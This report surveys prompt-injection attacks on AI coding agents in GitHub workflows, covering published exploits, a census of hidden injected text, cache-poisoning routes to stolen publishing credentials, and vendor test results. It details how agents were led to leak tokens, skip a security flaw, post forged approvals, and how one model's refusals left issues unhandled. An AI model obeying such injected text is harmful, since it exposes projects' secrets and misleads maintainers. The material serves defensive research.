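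A cloud agent's temporary machine usually holds less to steal than a developer's computer. The default network limits on Copilot's cloud agent and cloud Codex would probably have kept the data in Zhu and colleagues' tests from reaching an attacker's server. The planted code could still have run, however. Devin's default settings would have let the data through.

But neither Copilot nor Codex applies those limits to setup scripts. If the recipe site's maintainer copies an install command from another project's README into her setup script, any harmful code it fetches will run before the model reads the task.

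## What changes when an agent runs automatically on text from strangers?

Some projects run an agent inside a CI workflow, where it labels new issues, reviews pull requests or answers comments without anyone assigning it a task. If the recipe site's maintainer sets up an agent to label issues, it starts as soon as the visitor posts the request for a Spanish menu, before the maintainer has read it. The job usually has a token for the repository and an API key for using the vendor's model, and it may have other secrets too.

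GitHub workflows can include reusable parts called actions, and AI vendors publish their own. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files mentioning Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 mentioning OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 mentioning Google's Gemini CLI Action. The search doesn't show how many of these workflows respond to strangers.

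*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes two ways an outsider's text can do harm. It can lead the agent to misuse its tools, or it can shape an answer that a later script uses. The second can happen even when the agent has no tools. If the recipe site's workflow runs a script on whatever label the agent suggests, someone who controls the label may be able to control the script.

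### Which events run with secrets

A workflow's author chooses which events start it. That choice determines which version of the workflow runs and what it can access, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains.

| Event caused by an outsider | Version of the workflow that runs | Access |
|---|---|---|
| pull_request, from a fork | The one in the pull request | Read-only token, no other secrets |
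| pull_request_target | The one on the project's default branch | The project's secrets and a token that can write |
| A new issue or comment | The one on the default branch | Secrets are available; the author can limit the token |

GitHub withholds secrets in the first case because the outsider may have rewritten the workflow, and provides them in the second because only the project's own code runs by default. The workflow's author can undo this protection by having the workflow download and run the fork's code, a mistake known as a "pwn request".

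GitHub tightened these rules in 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard download step that refuses common forms of the mistake, though authors can opt out. It also scheduled a default block on pull_request_target in public repositories for 2 December, which a project can override by setting a policy.

Neither change stops a new issue from starting an agent. Both mainly protect against a stranger's code, but an agent can misbehave after reading a stranger's text. Administrators can separately restrict which people and events may start workflows, using controls that GitHub (2026) announced the same month.

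With the safer event, a pull request from a fork can't use the project's API key, so an agent that needs that key can't review it. This gives maintainers who want automatic reviews of outside contributions a reason to choose the riskier event.

### PromptPwnd and the vendors' defaults

Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described this problem in December 2025 for Aikido Security, which sells software that scans for it. By default, Claude Code Action and Codex Action ran only when someone with write access triggered them, but each had a setting that let anyone start the agent. With Codex, a project would also have to weaken a second protection before the attack worked.

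In its tests, Aikido could almost always obtain a privileged token when Claude's setting was open to everyone. This worked even when the workflow didn't put the outsider's text in the prompt, because Claude could find the text with its own tools.

Aikido's main example was the workflow that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI project. Aikido tested a private copy with dummy credentials. An issue about a broken login button also contained instructions for the agent, which copied its credentials into the issue's text. The agent could use only four commands, but one of them let it edit issues and therefore publish a secret.

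Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido says the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it doesn't name. Only collaborators could start some of the workflows it found, so a project with this pattern isn't necessarily open to attack by strangers.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Aonan Guan's *Comment and Control* described attacks on agents from three vendors. Guan found the first attack and worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on the others. In each attack, the stolen credentials left through GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them.

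| Agent | Where the instructions were | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | The agent posted an API key and a repository token as a security finding | Severity rating of 9.4 out of 10, one program blocked, new warnings in the documentation, $100 bounty |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments on it | The agent posted its API key in a public comment | New guardrail text in the model's instructions, $1,337 bounty |
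| Copilot's cloud agent | Hidden text in an issue | The agent put four credentials in a pull request | "Known" limitation of the design, $500 bounty |

The Claude attack could steal secrets through a fork's pull request only if the project had made secrets available to such requests. A maintainer had to assign the issue before the Copilot attack could start, so it wasn't automatic.

Copilot also had three protections that the other two agents lacked, and Guan got past all of them. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the agent's commands, but those commands could still read the credentials from other programs on the machine. A scanner checked the changes for secrets but didn't recognize the encoded credentials. The firewall allowed traffic to GitHub, where the agent was supposed to send its work.

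Guan hid the instructions in HTML comments. Trail of Bits had found in 2025 that GitHub removed such comments before passing an issue to Copilot's cloud agent. The two accounts conflict, and Guan doesn't explain why the filter failed.

GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying it couldn't reproduce the problem. It reopened the report after Guan used Copilot's code to show that the product was designed to prevent this kind of leak. Anthropic replied that its action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

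Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that the Claude attack should still work in principle because Anthropic had blocked one program and left the agent's other tools available, though he hadn't tried a full attack on the patched version. Google's change also left the agent's tools as they were. None of the vendors published a security advisory, according to Highload (*Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions*), so a project that had pinned its workflow to an older version might not learn that it was vulnerable.

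### Instruction files in an unmerged pull request

Isbarov and colleagues tested 11 attacks on workflows using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. Their program, GitInject, creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits the attack and checks the result. They ran each attack five times per model. On GitHub, every attack worked either all five times or not at all with a given model.

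The most serious attacks used instruction files. An outsider opened a pull request that added or changed CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. The workflow downloaded that version of the project, and the agent loaded the file as project guidance before reviewing the changes. The table shows how many attacks worked by each route, leaving out one that only ran up costs.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file in a pull request |
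|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (each) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash (each) | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In one comparison, researchers gave three Gemini models the same instruction to reveal an API key, either in a pull request's description or in GEMINI.md. It failed in all 15 runs when it was in the description and worked in all 15 when it was in GEMINI.md. The models could refuse the instruction, but in these runs they followed it when the product presented it as the project's own guidance.

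In another attack, which stole nothing, a pull request added an instruction file and code with a security flaw. The file contained an instruction for the reviewer, Claude, to leave that kind of code to another team. Claude didn't report the flaw, although it did in a run without the file. Copilot's code review avoids this attack because it reads instruction files from the base branch rather than from the pull request.

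An outsider could also waste the project's money with a very long pull request description. This worked on all four vendors' agents. With Claude, one such pull request cost $1.11 in model charges when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused.

The results for Claude and Codex may apply to fewer projects than they seem to. The researchers switched Gemini's workflow to `pull_request_target` because workflows triggered by `pull_request` get no secrets when the pull request comes from a fork. They left the Claude and Codex reviews on `pull_request` and don't explain how those agents would get their API keys when reviewing a fork. The attacks worked in the repositories the researchers built, but a project with GitHub's default restrictions might never run the agent on a stranger's pull request.

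GitHub's rules stopped one attack that had looked successful. When the pull request came from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. When the researchers repeated the attack from an outside fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub did not supply information the workflow required. A simulated test could easily miss a rule like this. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, the best of three simulated benchmarks missed 10, and the other two missed all 14.

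Zero successes in five runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to 43%. The researchers reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so some of the attacks may no longer work. Their paper doesn't include the companies' replies.

### What happened to Cline

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking the user. The rest of the package was unchanged, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). Cline replaced the version after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though that count can include repeat and automated installations. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable" rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according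 to The Hacker News (2026), so the package did reach people's machines.

The weakness began with a workflow that Cline added in December 2025 to sort new issues. It ran Claude, let anyone with a GitHub account start it, and allowed the agent to run commands. Khan's *Clinejection* explains how an attacker could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials:

1. The attacker puts an instruction in an issue's title, and Claude runs the attacker's program.
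2. The program replaces files in the repository's cache, where workflows store downloads for later use.
3. Cline's nightly release workflow loads those files and runs the attacker's code.
4. That code takes the credentials for publishing Cline's packages.

The attacker needed the agent only for the first step. The agent's token couldn't change Cline's code, but its workflow shared a cache with another workflow that could publish releases. The credentials for publishing nightly test versions could also publish the normal versions.

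Khan reported this on 1 January and got no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline then deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Eight days later, someone used that token to publish the altered package. Revoking it would have prevented the release, even after a successful injection.

The evidence that the real attacker used the agent is strong but indirect. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports recovering from a public archive a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened on Cline's repository on 28 January. Its title was copied from tests that Khan had left visible in a public repository. Khan had also noticed nightly workflow failures between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the result of a poisoned cache. On 10 February, an anonymous person told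 him they had working Cline credentials.

Bargury concludes with high confidence that this issue led to the theft. Khan, writing before Bargury's investigation, called the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious route but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. The attacker's scripts are gone, and neither account includes a log of Claude following the instruction in that issue. Cline's post-mortem confirms the weakness and the misuse of the token but doesn't identify the issue. The attacker probably got in through the agent, but this is less certain than the theft itself.

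In June 2026, GitHub blocked the second step for most projects. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) says that workflows that outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the default branch's cache. An injected instruction can still make an agent run a program, but the program can't normally use that cache to reach a release workflow.

### Attacks that didn't need the agent

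Later that February, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public repositories over ten days. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the account described itself as an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.5. In one project, it replaced CLAUDE.md with instructions to make an unauthorized change and post a false approval. The project's reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognized and refused two versions of the attack. The workflow also restricted which commands Claude could run, so the attack would probably have failed even if Claude had complied.

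The same campaign did serious damage elsewhere without deceiving a model. Trivy, a widely used security scanner, had an ordinary workflow that ran strangers' code with access to the project's secrets. The attacker used it to steal a token, then made the repository private and deleted years of releases. This kind of mistake is older than AI agents, and removing agents from CI workflows wouldn't have protected Trivy.

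### Model, vendor or project?

These incidents combined different faults, and a fix for one often left the others in place.

| Case | Model | Vendor's software | Project's configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI's issue workflow | Followed text in an issue | Let the agent edit issues while it held secrets | The same fault, since Google ran the project |
| Claude Code Security Review | Followed a pull request's title | Didn't limit the agent's tools or remove its credentials | Had to make secrets available to outsiders' pull requests |
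| GitInject's instruction files | Most models followed the file | Loaded files from an unmerged pull request as guidance | Had to allow automatic reviews of outside work |
| Cline | Followed an issue's title in Khan's tests | Offered a setting that let anyone start the agent | Turned it on, allowed commands and shared a cache with releases |

A project can configure its workflow carefully and still be exposed. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action removed credentials from the environment where the agent ran commands, but its file-reading tool worked outside that protection and could read the API key. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

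Elad Meged of Novee Security found similar problems when he tested the vendors' own repositories, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction set by the project, and Google's advisory gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic fixed each leak Meged reported, but he kept finding other ways to get secrets out. In *GitLost*, Levi also got private data out of GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows.

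Even the setting that exposed Cline isn't purely the project's responsibility. Sharma wrote in March 2026 that none of Anthropic's official examples let people without write access start the agent. But Isbarov and colleagues list an Anthropic example for sorting issues that lets anyone start the agent and doesn't restrict its tools. Anthropic may have added or changed the example after Sharma checked. None of the three Claude models tested in GitInject followed the injected instructions in attacks on that workflow, but a project that copied it would rely on the model to refuse them.

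## How common are injected instructions on GitHub, and do they work?

About one in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub contains a hidden attack on an AI agent. The figure comes from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a November 2026 census by Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware. Most of the hidden text they found was harmless, and two-thirds of it came from projects communicating with their own agents. When they replayed the attacks offline on five models, four followed none of them. But the attacks are concentrated in a few well-known projects, and the census leaves out several kinds of injection.

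### How the census worked

Nakibly and Babo used three collections of text:

- every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million in all;
- about 47.6 million issues, pull requests, comments and reviews from August 2025 to August 2026, taken from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub;
- the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars.

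The first two add up to 142.7 million items, but only the first is complete. In August 2026, GH Archive held roughly 2% as many issues as the researchers' own crawl. GH Archive was also their only source of comments, so they saw only a small sample of them.

In a trial on one month of GitHub text, a search for typical injection phrases, such as requests to disregard earlier instructions, found 123 candidates. Of these, 116 were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording or people discussing and testing prompt injection. The researchers therefore searched for hidden text instead. Their program extracted HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display. In READMEs it also looked for invisible characters, text in the page's background colour, and text hidden by styling.

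After the program removed routine markers left by known bots, about 4.9 million items (3.4%) still had hidden text. A fast model screened these items, and a stronger model re-examined those the first flagged. This left 13,141 apparent findings.

Most of these were the project's own template text. Many projects have a template for new issues or pull requests, and GitHub copies it into each one, including any hidden notes. If the recipe site's template had a hidden request for agents to identify themselves, the visitor's request for a Spanish menu would contain it too, and a classifier would attribute it to the visitor. The researchers compared each hidden passage with every version of the project's templates since August 2025 and removed the 7,890 of 13,141 items (60%) that contained only template text.

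They then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand, reading each item in full and checking the repository and, where relevant, its code. They dropped false alarms, owners' tests of their own agents, declared security tests, and markers that only ordinary scripts read. They counted a text as an attack if it was an attempt to make another party's agent act against that party, regardless of who wrote it. This includes an outsider telling a project's agent to skip a security check, but not a project configuring its own agent to skip an issue.

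The manual review mattered most for the attacks. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of those 1,019 were attacks. The model had given another 11 attacks a different label. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items that included every attack, but the paper doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Where most of them were |
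|---|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% | Issues and comments |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | Pull requests |
| Defensive notices to agents | 345 | 15% | Pull requests |
| Attacks | 43 | 2% | Issues |
| Total | 2,281 | 100% | |

The 2,281 findings, about 16 per million items, came from 435 repositories. Among the two million READMEs, 107 had hidden text for agents. The text steered what an agent writes in 80 of them, was defensive in 23, and was an attack in four.

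### Who the attackers targeted

Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed an agent that the project itself ran. Seventeen of those agents sorted issues, five worked in CI and two reviewed code. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably read the project's workflow first. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search company Elastic.

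One account distorts these figures. It posted the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories, telling any agent that tried to fix the issue to first star the account's other projects and follow the account. Excluding those 11 issues, three-quarters of the attacks addressed the project's own agent and 59% targeted the six companies.

Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets. In Google's Gemini CLI project, an ordinary-looking report about a crash contained a hidden comment. The comment told the agent that finds duplicate issues to copy the repository's token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

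Another 16, including the 11 bait issues, were attempts to use the agent for a side job. In one case, the owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that users requested. One user requested a new command and also asked the agent to award them a million points and keep this secret during review.

The other eight tried to fake an agent's verdict. For example, an issue in Microsoft's agent-framework project contained a fake note saying that someone had already reviewed the issue and telling the sorting agent to let it through.

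The four attacks in READMEs were two distinct attacks, each duplicated in a renamed repository. One, added by the project's own lead developer, told visitors' agents to buy a crypto asset. The other told coding agents to carry out a long download and training procedure without asking the user to confirm. Its author may have meant this as a convenience, but it removes a check that the user might want. The researchers also examined 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories and found no attacks.

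Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several targets pay bounties for reports of such attacks. Nakibly and Babo still counted the six attacks because those services can receive real secrets.

Maintainers seldom removed the hidden text. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with that text intact. Eight had disappeared, but seven of those were bait issues whose repositories no longer existed. Only one attacked project, Microsoft's Wassette, had taken the attack down. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read it.

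### Notices and settings

Defensive notices mostly set rules for agents that contributors use. Of the 313 defensive notices in the complete crawl, 56% told agents to leave part of the pull request for a person to complete. The OpenHands projects, for example, reserve a section for a human to vouch for the testing, and Vexa's notice forbids agents from ticking a legal certification.

About a third of the instructions were requests for agents to identify themselves, such as the one in Fleet's template for the name of the tool and model. An agent complied with that request in the pull request that the researchers examined. Only 4% were traps, such as a request to add robot emojis to the title, which would show maintainers that an agent had written the submission.

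Three organizations, OpenHands, PostHog and Vexa, wrote 69% of the defensive notices in the crawl. Agents probably encounter these notices much more often than the count suggests, because the template check removed every item whose only hidden text came from a template.

About 40% of the 374 attempts to steer output were settings for a team's AI reviewer, including 43 that asked for reviews in Japanese. Another 11% were plans written for an agent and hidden from human readers. One plan, in a project of type definitions for the pandas data library, described how to split a large pull request into five. It was harmless, but a person approving that work would not have seen the plan the agent read.

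A few cases are less clearly harmless. For example, the screenpipe project asks agents to add its promotional header to every source file they create or edit, even in other projects. Nakibly and Babo classify this as steering, but it would also fit their definition of an attack, since a user probably doesn't want advertising in unrelated code.

### Coordination markers

In most of the 1,519 coordination findings, agents were leaving messages for one another. In the aidevops project, an agent posts a hidden claim with its name and the time before working on an issue. It then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim takes the issue. In about a quarter of the findings, a maintainer or template gave the project's AI an instruction. For instance, a maintainer of the database ClickHouse told the project's AI reviewer to include a particular word in its report.

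Such markers rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 10.1 in September. They account for nearly all the growth in hidden text for agents, which rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. The number of attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. The practice is still uncommon: five projects accounted for 56% of the markers, and the median repository that used them had one star.

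Anyone who can comment on a thread can type the same marker. If the recipe site's agents claimed issues this way, a visitor could post a false claim and the agents would leave that issue alone. A false approval could do more damage. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check.

A forged marker's success depends on whether the script or model reading it checks who posted it. A script can look up the author, but a model can consider the author only if the product supplies that information. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine the projects' code for such checks. Forgery is a plausible risk that nobody has yet observed. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a real marker, and the fake note in Microsoft's project used a format that the attacker had invented.

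### Replaying the attacks

The census doesn't show whether any of the 43 attacks worked on its target. To estimate whether they could, the researchers gave each one to five models. Each model received the issue or pull request as raw text, with a short system prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. It could request four mock tools, for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded the requests without carrying them out.

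Each model received every item twice, once as posted and once without HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs (43 items × 5 models × 2 versions). The table gives the number of responses out of 43.

| Model | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
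| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 19% of the attacks, seven fully and one in part. Seven of those eight attacks targeted agents that sort issues, and small models are the natural choice for that job because it runs on every new issue. Luna followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. It followed none of the 11 bait issues and 25% of the other attacks.

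The other models' results are encouraging but don't establish that the models are safe. Zero successes in 43 independent attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%, and these attacks weren't all independent, because 11 used the same bait. Each model gave only one response, so the researchers had to judge multi-step attacks by their first step. A real product's system prompt and tools could also make an attack easier or harder. Isbarov and colleagues avoided that problem by using live GitHub workflows, but tested attacks they had designed themselves.

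No model followed an attack after the researchers removed the HTML comments. This was almost certain to happen, because every attack was in a comment and an action counted as compliance only if the same model didn't take it when the comments were missing. The result does confirm that the visible text alone wasn't enough to make the models carry out these attacks. It provides little evidence about attacks in visible text, which removing comments would leave in place.

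Refusing to answer stopped the attacks, but it also left the issue unlabelled or the code unreviewed. Someone who only wanted to disrupt a project could therefore add hidden text that makes the agent refuse. Opus gave no answer in 22 runs, and in the other 21 it neither followed the instruction nor mentioned it, so a maintainer would have learned nothing about the attack.

Some refusals persisted without the hidden text, apparently because of the visible report, so an honest bug report about credentials might also be refused. Haiku and Sonnet often responded more usefully by completing the legitimate task and pointing out the injection.

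### How GitHub compares with the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) looked for injections on ordinary websites. It found 12,075 in 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, or about 10 per million. Nakibly and Babo put the study's rate at roughly 13 per million pages, close to GitHub's 16, but that figure comes from dividing the injections found through three sources by the number of pages in Common Crawl alone.

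Even the corrected figures aren't directly comparable. Khodayari and colleagues searched both visible and hidden text for known phrases, while the GitHub census searched for hidden text with any wording. In addition, two-thirds of the GitHub findings are projects' messages to their own agents, a category the web study doesn't have. Excluding those leaves 762 findings in 142.7 million, or about 5 per million.

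Injections on the web and on GitHub differ more clearly in purpose than in rate. The largest group on the web was meant to disrupt whatever was reading the page, for example by asking for random numbers. Others were meant to protect personal information or copyright, or to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections from all three sources (about 0.1%) were attempts to extract secrets or a system prompt. On GitHub, 19 of 2,281 findings (0.8%) were attempts to steal secrets. This difference is consistent with attackers going where agents hold credentials, since an agent in a CI workflow usually has access to much more worth stealing than a program that summarizes web pages.

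Injections in web pages also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats. Small models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received a page as plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML, where the markup can show that the text was hidden. The raw text in the GitHub replay also showed that the attack was in a comment, but Luna still followed some of the instructions.

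Google searched Common Crawl for injected instructions and found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to promote a business. The malicious examples were unsophisticated, but they increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects more of them because agents are becoming more useful targets and attackers can now automate their work.

### Does a low rate mean that projects are safe?

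The average rate is a poor guide to the risk for any particular project. At that rate, if the recipe site received 100 issues and comments a year, it could expect one hidden attack every 33,000 years, but Gemini CLI received four between March and August 2026. A well-known project whose agent reads every new issue should expect attacks, even though most projects may never receive one.

The census also covers only hidden text, so it doesn't count instructions in plain sight, in code, in commit messages or in instruction files. A crawl would probably miss the swap that Khan demonstrated against Copilot, since the attacker restores the original issue within moments. The census may also have missed attacks because Luna, the model that followed 19% of the attacks in the replay, did the first screening. The researchers marked the hidden text as data and told Luna not to follow it, but they can't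 recover an attack that the screening missed.

The census excludes the issue that probably led to the theft from Cline, because the instruction was in the issue's visible title and so falls outside the census's definition. The issue dates from the period the census covers, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces it through GH Archive, which the census also used. If the issue was the starting point, the injection with the best-documented consequences isn't among the 43.

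A shortage of attacks also doesn't mean that projects are well defended. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to the ones it had exploited. Attackers may have easier options. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that someone with stolen GitHub credentials opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories in November 2026. The attacker's program then ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent out their secrets, without needing a model to follow injected instructions.

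The numbers could also change quickly. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 posts with hidden commands that Radware found in 61 repositories, most posted within 43 minutes on 1 September. The census excludes such attacks because they target workflows that paste an issue's text straight into a command, rather than agents. A campaign of the same size aimed at agents would nearly triple the census's count of attacks.

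## Which design choices reduce the exposure, and what do they cost?

Restricting what an agent can reach is the most dependable defence against theft, because the restriction still holds after the model has followed an injected instruction. It does much less against harmful code, since a coding agent has to be able to change code. To keep harmful code out, a project relies on the model to resist injected instructions and on whoever reads the diff. All of these defences have drawbacks. For example, a helpful comment may never reach the agent, or a test run may have to wait for approval.

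Zhade (2025), in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure*, lists six rules for the agents that GitHub hosts:

- People can see all the text that guides the agent.
- A firewall limits the agent's network access.
- The agent gets only the sensitive information it needs.
- The agent can't make an irreversible change without a person.
- Records name both the agent and the person who started it.
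- The agent takes text only from authorized users.

The rule about irreversible changes protects against less than it seems to, because a pull request on a public project can leak a password before anyone merges it. The rule about records helps mostly after an attack. Zhade asks who gave the order when a maintainer assigns a stranger's issue to Copilot. GitHub's commit records name the maintainer, so on the recipe site only the issue would show the visitor's part in the request.

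### Filtering what the model receives

GitHub tries to remove invisible characters and masked HTML before Copilot's cloud agent receives an issue, so that a maintainer who approves the issue has seen everything the agent will read. All 43 attacks in Radware's census were in HTML comments, and no model followed them once the researchers had removed the comments. But Trail of Bits and Guan both got hidden text past GitHub's filter. The filter also doesn't block visible instructions, such as the issue title that probably started the theft from Cline.

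Removing hidden text also removes a lot of text that isn't an attack. A filter that drops every comment would lose about 52 other messages for each attack, based on the 2,281 hidden messages to agents that the census found. Some of those are projects' own notices, such as requests for agents to identify themselves. A project can move a notice into visible text, where people have to read past it, or into an instruction file, which some agents never load.

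GitHub made a different choice for GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents inside CI workflows. GitHub's *Security Architecture* shows that the system replaces the angle brackets around HTML tags with parentheses. A hidden comment then reaches the model as ordinary text, whether it contains a project's notice or an attack, but a maintainer viewing the issue's page still can't see it. This choice conflicts with Zhade's first rule, and it is defensible only because the rest of the system is designed for an agent that will sometimes be misled.

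Copilot's cloud agent filters comments by author, a method that works on both visible and hidden text. Agentic Workflows has four levels of trust, based on who wrote an item and whether anyone has merged it. In public repositories, the default level admits text from owners, members and collaborators. Maintainers can also block particular accounts, or let trusted reviewers admit an item by labelling it.

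Filtering issues by author would have kept the Cline issue out of an agent's search results, because an unknown account wrote it. It would not have stopped the 11 bait issues in the census, because the account that posted them owned the repositories. Removing hidden text would have stopped those 11 but missed the Cline issue, so neither filter can replace the other.

GitHub also describes the author filter as acting on what the agent requests through its tools. The text of the event that starts a workflow takes a separate route, where software cleans it up. A workflow that puts each new issue into the agent's prompt would therefore seem to give the model a stranger's words at any trust level. That is hard to avoid when the agent's job is to sort strangers' bug reports. For other jobs, keeping strangers' text from the agent has a smaller drawback. On the recipe site, the agent would not see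 the advice from the two people who explained where the language switch should go, so the maintainer would have to pass it on.

### How well models resist injected instructions

AI companies mostly test resistance to injection either with an automated attacker that adapts its attempts to the model being tested, or with a fixed set of attacks that people wrote against other models. The fixed set is easier to reuse but doesn't show what an attacker could do after practising on the tested model.

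The most relevant numbers for coding come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the safety test report published with the model, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026). Attackers who could adapt and had 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the newer model matched or improved on Fable 5 in each type of environment, including coding.

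A model that resists injected instructions when coding may not resist them in other work. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Devin has a browser as well as a command line, so the coding figure alone would be a poor guide to its exposure. Opus 4.8 resisted injection less well than Opus 4.6 in coding, either because the test became harder or because the model became less resistant, so it is risky to compare figures from different system cards.

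OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which combines coding with other kinds of work, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the injections in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%. It also reports results for 1,810 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected from its public competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

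The failure rate in OpenAI's own tests fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but on Gray Swan's attacks it fell only about threefold. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and the models may have improved most against the kinds of attacks that attacker uses.

| Model | Tasks | Could attackers adapt to the model? | Attempts | Attack success |
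|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Yes | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Yes | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tool use and computer use | No | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use | No | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tool use and computer use | No | Up to 15 | 27.0% |

The Opus 5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It isn't directly comparable with Astra's, even though Gray Swan ran both tests. Between July and September, Anthropic's version of the benchmark grew by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The companies' models also ran with different safeguards. In Anthropic's September test, some requests set off a filter for cybersecurity risks, and an older Claude model answered them instead.

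Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, its model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute attack rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time in a Gray Swan test from late 2025. Because of its age, that test is weak evidence about either company's current models.

The same test shows how much retrying helps an attacker. One strong attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the formula used earlier for repeated attempts would give

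1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others. Repeated attempts don't guarantee success, but a low average can hide a few vulnerable scenarios, and attackers will look for those.

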